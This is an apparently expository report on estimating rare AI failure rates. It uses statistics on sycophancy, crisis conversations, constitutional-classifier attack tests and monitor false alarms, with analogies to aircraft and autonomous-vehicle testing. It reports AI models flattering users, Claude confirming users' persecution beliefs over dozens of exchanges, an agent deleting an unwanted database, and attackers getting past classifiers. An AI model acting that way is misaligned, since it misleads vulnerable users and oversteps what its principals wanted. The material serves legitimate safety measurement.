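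Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Alternatively, as models improved, users may have sent less feedback about simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of troubling conversations in the feedback.

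A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), shows how the choice between harm per session and total harm arises in practice. It sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these, or 6%, asked for personal guidance. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 9% of the guidance conversations. The same kind of fault led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

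Sycophancy was most frequent in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% in those about relationships. But relationships were a much more common subject, at 12% of the guidance conversations. They accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations, more than any other topic. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because of this total, whereas ranking topics by rate alone would have put spirituality first.

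Anthropic then trained its next models on synthetic relationship conversations. In a stress test built from real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the reduction, since many things change between model generations.

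### Signs of crisis in conversations with ChatGPT

The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describe the user's state, regardless of how the model replied. OpenAI worked with clinicians on detailed guides to the signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, then used them to estimate how often these signs appear in ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size. The last two columns below apply its rates to 800 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day.

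| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 250,000 |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 750,000 |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the number of people. The suicide rate for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

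OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000. If the detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the count would double. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

When a message comes from someone in crisis, any failure is in the reply. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate replies in mental health conversations by 65%, but it doesn't report the starting rate, so the amount of harm avoided is unknown. If 10% of the replies to those 250,000 daily messages had been inadequate before the update, it would prevent about 16,000 bad replies a day, compared with about 1,600 if the starting rate had been 1%.

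OpenAI measured the same update in several ways, allowing a rare comparison between improvement on difficult test cases and improvement in real traffic. The first column below shows the reduction in unacceptable answers on the difficult tests, calculated from the share of acceptable answers OpenAI reports. For mental health, for example, the acceptable share rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

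| Reduction in inadequate responses | Difficult tests | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The difficult tests were stress tests, so their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and the amount of improvement may also differ in ordinary traffic. The tests showed a larger improvement from the update than the traffic estimates did for mental health and emotional reliance, but a similar one for self-harm.

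The clinicians also rated answers to difficult conversations, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5, so their column isn't directly comparable with the others. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure this kind of failure.

The update's effect was also fairly specific. OpenAI reports in the accompanying test results that the share of acceptable answers barely changed for threatening hate (78.0% to 79.1%) or extremism (93.3% to 92.5%). A safeguard's success against one kind of failure is therefore little indication of how well the system handles another.

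### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in common, short ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

Long conversations would fail more often than short ones even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more responses. Suppose each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. A conversation with five responses then has a 0.05% chance of containing an unsafe response, and a conversation with 200 has about a 2% chance. OpenAI's statement implies that the chance per response also rises as the conversation continues.

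The Claude data fit this but don't prove it. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion escalated as the conversation went on. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 exchanges or more confirming users' beliefs that they were being watched or persecuted. In the guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user didn't. But a person in crisis may also write more, so length could be a sign of an existing problem as well as a cause of failure.

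Anthropic says its safeguards mainly work on individual exchanges and may therefore miss patterns that develop over time. For example, a filter that checks each message separately cannot detect that a user's beliefs have become steadily stranger over an evening.

Like the PocketOS session, a long conversation may begin as routine use and become an edge case, though here only because of its length. A test made up of single questions will miss the weakness.

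It also matters whether someone wants to remove a safeguard or improve it. In the value formula, removing a safeguard loses *npse*, where *e* is the share of failures it prevents, while making it perfect gains *nps*(1 − *e*). If *e* falls from 90% in short conversations to 30% in long ones, removing the safeguard does less damage per expected failure in the long ones, because it prevents fewer of them, but perfecting it is worth seven times as much. Weak safeguards in unusual sessions are therefore a reason to govern those sessions better, but little guide to how much damage losing the current safeguards would do.

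OpenAI has tried to make its models more reliable in long conversations, and in October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult ones. A similar problem can affect agents. In 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI found this behaviour because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It then paused access while it wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards.

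### A safeguard tested in both difficult and everyday chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard for risks that emerge across separate conversations. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. If someone says in one conversation that they intend to hurt a person and asks an innocent-looking question in the next, the summary lets ChatGPT connect the two.

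In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also trained the model to recognise warning signs within a single long conversation, where safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI then tested the summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. The safeguard therefore appears to help considerably in rare, dangerous conversations without making ordinary ones worse. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has tested a single safeguard on both kinds of input, and it supports the view that a well-targeted safeguard can run in every conversation with little downside for users.

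But the difficult tests measured whether the response was safe, while the everyday test measured whether people liked it. Sharma and colleagues found that users sometimes prefer conversations that may harm them, so the summaries could have made everyday responses safer or less safe without affecting people's preference.

The improvements are also hard to convert into failures prevented, because OpenAI reports only the change. If the 50% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, which would remove one failure in eight, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three in four.

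### Constitutional classifiers on and off

The clearest comparison of a system with and without a safeguard concerns deliberate attacks. Constitutional classifiers are filters that check users' messages and the model's answers, and block content prohibited under a written set of principles. Anthropic developed them mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early prototype resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

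Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers (19 conversations), a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

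If one conversation in a million were a serious attack of the kind in the test, the classifiers would prevent an average of 0.82 harmful answers per million conversations and add 3,800 refusals, nearly all of them of harmless requests. They would be worth having if one harmful answer was worse than about 4,700 unnecessary refusals. Most people would probably accept that for detailed help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, but the same filter would be hard to justify against minor rudeness. This hypothetical calculation also ignores the 23.7% increase in the computing required.

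A fixed set of prompts also can't show how well a safeguard holds up against people who learn from their failures. In a public demonstration Anthropic held in February 2025, 339 participants tried to get past the classifiers. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, though only on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

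In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The test was a shadow deployment, in which a system evaluates live traffic without affecting what users receive. The successor would have refused 0.05% of requests, an 87% drop from the original system according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

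That comparison overstates the successor's improvement because it sets the new 0.05% against the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which came from different conversations and a different model. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the reduction was only about a third. An intermediate design refused even less, at 0.036%. These refusal rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

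Cunningham and colleagues also hired people to attack the systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system and one in about 198,000 against the new one, so the rate fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts.

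The new system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on only one success. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would have been roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one. The new system is probably more robust, especially since no attack got answers to all eight questions, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

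These experiments show that a safeguard can sharply reduce harmful answers under attack while refusing very few ordinary requests. The results don't extend to edge cases in general, because failures also occur when nobody is seeking a harmful answer or adapting to a filter. A weapons filter would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting a database that nobody wanted deleted, and it doesn't help a parent with an unusual question about medicine get the correct answer.

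These experiments also used ordinary traffic only to measure how much the classifiers disrupted routine use. If the classifiers prevented harm in an ordinary conversation, that would count as another refusal. The comparison therefore shows that the classifiers cause little disruption to routine use, but not how much harm they prevent there.

### Combining counts with on/off comparisons

Failure counts alone can be badly misleading about the value of a safeguard, because the safeguard has already reduced them. Let *r*ᵢ be the failure rate that researchers observe in sessions of kind *i* with the safeguard running. If the rate without it would be *p*ᵢ and the safeguard prevents a share *e*ᵢ of the failures, then *r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ). The harm it avoids in these sessions is

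*V*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ *s*ᵢ *r*ᵢ *e*ᵢ / (1 − *e*ᵢ).

Removing a safeguard that prevents half of all failures would double the failure rate, while removing one that prevents 99% would multiply it by 100. Two kinds of session can therefore have the same observed failure rate even though removing the safeguard would do far more damage in one of them. A very low rate in routine use could mean that routine use is harmless or that its safeguards work extremely well.

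Counts supply *r*ᵢ and on/off comparisons supply *e*ᵢ, but the two kinds of study mostly can't be combined yet because they don't measure the same failure. Anthropic has published the rate of disempowerment potential in real conversations, but not how common it would be without Claude's safety training. For the first classifiers, the measured effect implies that they stopped 18 or 19 harmful answers for each one that got through, but the number that get through in real use is missing. OpenAI's crisis figures come closest to supplying both. A 65% reduction means that the update prevents almost two inadequate responses for each one that remains, but OpenAI hasn't published how many remain.

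Even *p*ᵢ may depend on the safeguard. People who know that a weapons filter exists may not bother to attack the model, but would start if Anthropic removed it. A test with a fixed set of prompts does not measure this deterrent effect, so it may underestimate the filter's value. But a filter that refuses too much could send users to a less protected service, and some of the harm it appears to prevent would then occur there.

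Switching off crisis safeguards for a random group of users would directly measure their effect, but it would be indefensible. A developer could instead take a random sample of logged conversations, add enough of the rare kinds to measure them reliably, and generate new responses, unseen by users, with and without the safeguards. OpenAI's replay study already regenerates responses in real conversations, though its purpose is to forecast how new models would behave. A grader could then apply the same definition of failure to routine and rare sessions, and the developer could weight the results by how common each kind is. To estimate severity, researchers would still have to follow up with people after their conversations, as Anthropic proposes to do through interviews.

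## What a sample can show about a rare failure

The counts from Claude's traffic were possible because even the severe cases appeared hundreds of times in the sample. A developer looking for something much rarer may examine thousands of sessions and find nothing. A sample with no failures rules out a high failure rate but not a low one, and the larger the sample, the lower the rate it can rule out.

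### The rule of three

If each session fails independently with probability *p*, a sample of *n* sessions is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

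If the true rate were above this bound, a sample of that size would have had less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test. The rule is familiar in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Eypasch and colleagues, who in 1995 advocated reporting an upper bound for complications that have not yet occurred.

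| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean sessions needed (95% confidence) | Clean sessions needed (99% confidence) | Chance that a failure this rare appears in 1 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 9.5% |

If a failure occurs once in 10 million sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 − *e*^(−0.1), which is 9.5%. A developer who checked a million sessions would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten, yet a service with 100 million sessions a day would produce it about ten times a day. Finding no failures in a million sessions shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 300 failures a day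 at that service.

Public safety tests are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would give none on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73.1% of the time, and none on AdvBench (520 prompts) 59.4% of the time. The largest test in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a result with no harmful answers puts an upper bound of about 1 in 700 on the rate of harmful answers. Since these are stress tests, we can infer little about ordinary traffic even from that bound.

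Developers also look for many kinds of failure at once. If they check for 100 kinds and find none, each of the 100 bounds has its own chance of being wrong. One remedy is to divide the 5% by 100, which changes the bound from 3/*n* to about 7.6/*n*, so they need about 2.5 times as many sessions to cover the whole list.

A list of known failures leaves out those nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the total probability of these unseen failure modes. A standard estimate of the chance that the next session brings a new mode is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 3,000 sessions contain 12 such modes, the estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. The paper's bound is meant to hold however often the tester checks the results before deciding to stop. To test it, the paper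 treated 4,961 sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset as the entire population, so that the true probability was known, and simulated 1,000 evaluations of 3,000 sessions each. But the simulations used a fixed taxonomy of failures, which real testers don't have for problems they haven't imagined.

### What breaks the bound

The rule of three applies to independent sessions, and a large test may contain few of them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. If a model had passed all 9,000, the rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 3,000 on its failure rate for those 90 prompts. But if failure depends mainly on the prompt, the 9,000 responses provide little more evidence about other prompts than 90 would, and the bound for other prompts is closer to 1 in 30.

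Survey statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*, where *m* is the number of responses per prompt and *c* is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With *m* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, the 9,000 responses are equivalent to about 830 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 275. Finding rare inputs requires new prompts, although repeating prompts is a good way to find rare outputs.

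Distribution shift can cause a larger error than dependence. Suppose a test finds no failures in 3,000 sessions, but 2% of real sessions are long agent runs of a kind the test left out. The test bounds the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 for the other 98% but gives no bound for the long runs. In the worst case, every long run fails and the overall rate is about 2.1%, which is 21 times the bound the developer thought the test had established. Testing more sessions of the kinds already covered would barely lower that worst-case rate.

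Updates cause a similar problem, because the clean sessions come from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that only a long period of use without failures seems to give confidence in a fix. Strictly, a developer who finds a failure, retrains the model and tests again should restart the count of clean sessions. Old results remain relevant if the change was small, but nobody has a good way to calculate how relevant.

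Graders also miss failures. If a grader detects a share *d* of them, a sample that looks clean gives a bound of about 3/(*dn*) instead of 3/*n*. Missing half the failures doubles the bound, which a larger sample can make up for. But if the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible invented deadline, *d* is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough to bound its rate. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The study with 90 prompts reports its rates under three definitions. The first counts only harmful responses, the second adds responses that should have been refusals, and the third adds gibberish. The choice of definition directly affects the study's forecast of failures in use.

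### False alarms when failures are rare

A grader that wrongly flags harmless sessions makes failures look more common than they are, and when failures are rare, this is often a bigger problem than missing some of them. Suppose that 10 of 1 million sessions are bad, and that a grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 9 bad sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct, even though it judges 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

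If *q* is the prevalence, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

In this example, *f* would have to fall from 1,000 in a million to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be correct. Catching all ten bad sessions instead of nine would hardly increase the share of correct flags.

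Counting every flag as a failure would overestimate the prevalence about a hundredfold. In theory, the developer could calculate the true prevalence as (flag rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), but this requires an extremely accurate value of *f*. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions but the developer believes the rate is 0.09%, the formula gives 121 bad sessions. If the developer believes it is 0.11%, the result is negative.

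A better approach is to have people read all 1,009 flagged sessions. They find the 9 real failures, and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct total of 10. The reviewers must be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add ten failures that never happened and more than double the count. Reading a hundred harmless transcripts for every bad one could also make them careless. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that an industrial alarm's effect on safety depends on the operators' training as well as on the rates of false and missed alarms.

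A developer also has to estimate the 0.9, and can do so using known failures, but these are probably the easiest to detect. If the monitor actually catches only 30% of failures, the 9 confirmed cases imply a total of 30, and the other 21 are in sessions that nobody read.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Reviewers who can't read all of a million sessions can choose which ones to read. Suppose a broader monitor flags 10,000 of them. One in 100 of the flagged sessions contains a failure, compared with one in 100,000 of the other 990,000. The flagged sessions then contain 100 of the roughly 110 failures.

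A uniform random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain 0.11 failures on average, and about 90% of such samples would contain none. Stratified sampling divides the sessions into groups, here flagged and unflagged, and samples each one separately. If reviewers read 500 sessions from each group, still 1,000 in total, they can expect about 5 failures, nearly all of them from the flagged group.

The raw result, 5 in 1,000, is about 45 times the true prevalence because the sample overrepresents flagged sessions by design. Weighting each sampled session by the number of sessions it represents corrects for this. A flagged session in the sample represents 10,000/500 = 20 sessions, and an unflagged one represents 990,000/500 = 1,980. Five failures in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample therefore give an estimate of 5 × 20 = 100 failures per million sessions, close to the true 110.

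This estimate is much more uncertain than it looks. Five failures in 500 flagged sessions are consistent with about 30 to 230 failures in the whole flagged group. In the unflagged group, no failures in 500 sessions gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, which would be about 5,900 failures. The true number is about 10, but the sample can't show that. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group because it is so large.

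The stratified sample puts a looser upper limit on the total number of failures than the uniform one. A uniform sample of 1,000 sessions with no failures limits the total to about 3,000, while the stratified sample still allows around 6,000. If the failure rate in each group were known, the most precise estimate of the total would come from spending about three-quarters of the reviews on the unflagged group. A developer who wants examples to learn from would do better to read mostly flagged sessions. To show that the unflagged group contains fewer than 100 failures, reviewers would need to read almost 30,000 unflagged sessions without finding one. This workload is one reason researchers use importance sampling, which extends the weighting idea, and extrapolation from less extreme cases.

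### Aircraft software and the billion-hour requirement

Engineers ran into the same limits decades ago, with much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from a single system, and an aircraft has many systems.

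They ask what a tester can conclude from *t*₀ hours without a failure, assuming a constant failure rate and no prior knowledge of what it is. The probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is therefore 50%. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, the software must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. By the same formula, a million clean AI sessions give a 50% chance that the next million will be clean, and a 95% chance that about the next 53,000 will be. A service with 100 million sessions a day would run that many in about 45 seconds.

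Debugging leaves rare faults behind because common ones show up early and get fixed. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution. A system with a clean record after many repairs may therefore still contain many rare faults.

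Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. For software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated an expected wait of 1,141,550 years before a single test copy fails. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. They allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly: if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. But slower systems usually take longer to test on each input, and someone still has to check whether every answer is correct.

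AI developers have an easier task than aircraft engineers because they can run very many copies of a model in parallel, and few of them need to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. They are more likely to struggle with getting realistic inputs and grading outputs reliably. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar change in software engineering in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years. They note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation and the procedure that judges the outputs can be trusted. They also explain that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, although their earlier work is commonly read as setting a fixed numerical limit.

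Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

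### Test miles for self-driving cars

In the best-known version of the argument, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. The times in the table, from their RAND report *Driving to Safety*, assume a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
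|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Miles to measure a rate at the human level to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

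All these figures are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, about a two-hundredth of that distance.

In the table, more severe harms require longer tests because they are rarer. A developer could learn about crashes in a few years and still know almost nothing about deaths. Small improvements are even harder to prove. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" and called for other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, along with regulation designed to adapt as evidence comes in.

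In a 2025 mailing list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones disputed the calculation, calling the 400-year figure silly and asking why anyone would assume only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether testing can justify allowing mass use in the first place, which is a different question from whether cars already in mass use have turned out to be safe.

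Both are right about their own question, and the difference matters a lot for AI. A chatbot with 100 million sessions a day has 30 million in about seven hours. If all of those were free of failures and somebody could label them correctly, they would be enough to establish a bound of 1 in 10 million on the failure rate. But users would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected. Strigini also accepts that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging car in unchanging conditions. He defends the calculation as a best case, since a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

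A more constructive reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines road tests with earlier evidence about a car's design, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. A simplified example with AI sessions shows the appeal and the danger of this approach. Suppose a developer has good grounds to be 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10 million sessions, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean sessions, the probability of the higher failure rate drops from 10% to about 0.5%. Testing alone would need 30 million sessions to support a similar claim.

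But if the bad possibility is a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same 3,000 sessions reduce the doubt only from 10% to 9.7%. The conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that the test can't check, so the method is meant to avoid optimistic choices. The follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, and that the advantages are substantial if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Such expectations are harder to justify for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can inspect part by part.

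Waiting for proof can also do harm. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing automated vehicles sooner, and so letting them improve faster, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. This supports accepting some uncertainty when the existing alternative, human driving, already kills many people, but it doesn't make the vehicles' safety any easier to demonstrate beforehand. The argument is weaker for an AI use with no comparably dangerous alternative.

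### Relying on several safeguards

Engineers can also avoid needing an extremely reliable component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs a lower risk, separate safety mechanisms have to provide the further reduction. An AI developer might similarly combine a model that fails in 1 in 10,000 sessions with a monitor that misses 1 in 100 failures, and claim that only one session in a million contains an uncaught failure.

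This multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no worse at catching the model's actual failures than at catching the failures used to test it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

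The same could easily happen when one language model monitors another, particularly if both were trained on similar data. In the worst case, the monitor misses all of the model's failures and the combined rate stays at 1 in 10,000. An enforced limit, such as a restricted access token, avoids this problem.

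## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures uses little of the information a language model can provide. Suppose a model refuses two dangerous requests. It might answer one of them once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion, but the failure count is zero for both. A developer can tell the requests apart by sending each one many times, or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Several research groups have used this extra information to estimate failure rates well below what a test of the same size could show directly.

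### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in deployment from a much smaller test. Even if none of 1,000 test queries produces a failure, some come closer than others, and the closest ones show how the risk grows with the number of queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is roughly the level that 1 query in 100 exceeds, and the highest is roughly the level that 1 in 1,000 exceeds. The developer wants to know the level that 1 in 100,000 exceeds, but the test is probably too small to contain such a query.

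Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they can't go above 100%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where the logarithms are natural. The score is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1%, 0.37 for 50% and 4.60 for 99%, and it has no upper limit. They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this shape makes the logarithm of *S*(ψ) almost a straight line at high scores:

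log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only 1 query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the opposite sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it in their paper. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. The forecast score can be converted back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

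Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 1%. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −15.58, and gives the following forecasts.

| Share of queries above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | forecast |
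| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% | forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the score rises by the same amount, but the probability grows by a smaller factor than before. Multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 100% in the last row.

A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that is worse than the 13% forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the riskiest of *n* queries exceeds the 1-in-*n* level about 63% of the time.

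Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If every query in the example followed the same line, a test of 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would have about a 7% chance of showing a failure. A deployment of 100,000 queries would produce about seven failures, with fewer than one, on average, coming from the riskiest query.

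### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues needed to test the method on deployments whose true risk they already knew. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked those forecasts against deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

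The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, rather than a line to the ten highest. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
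| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

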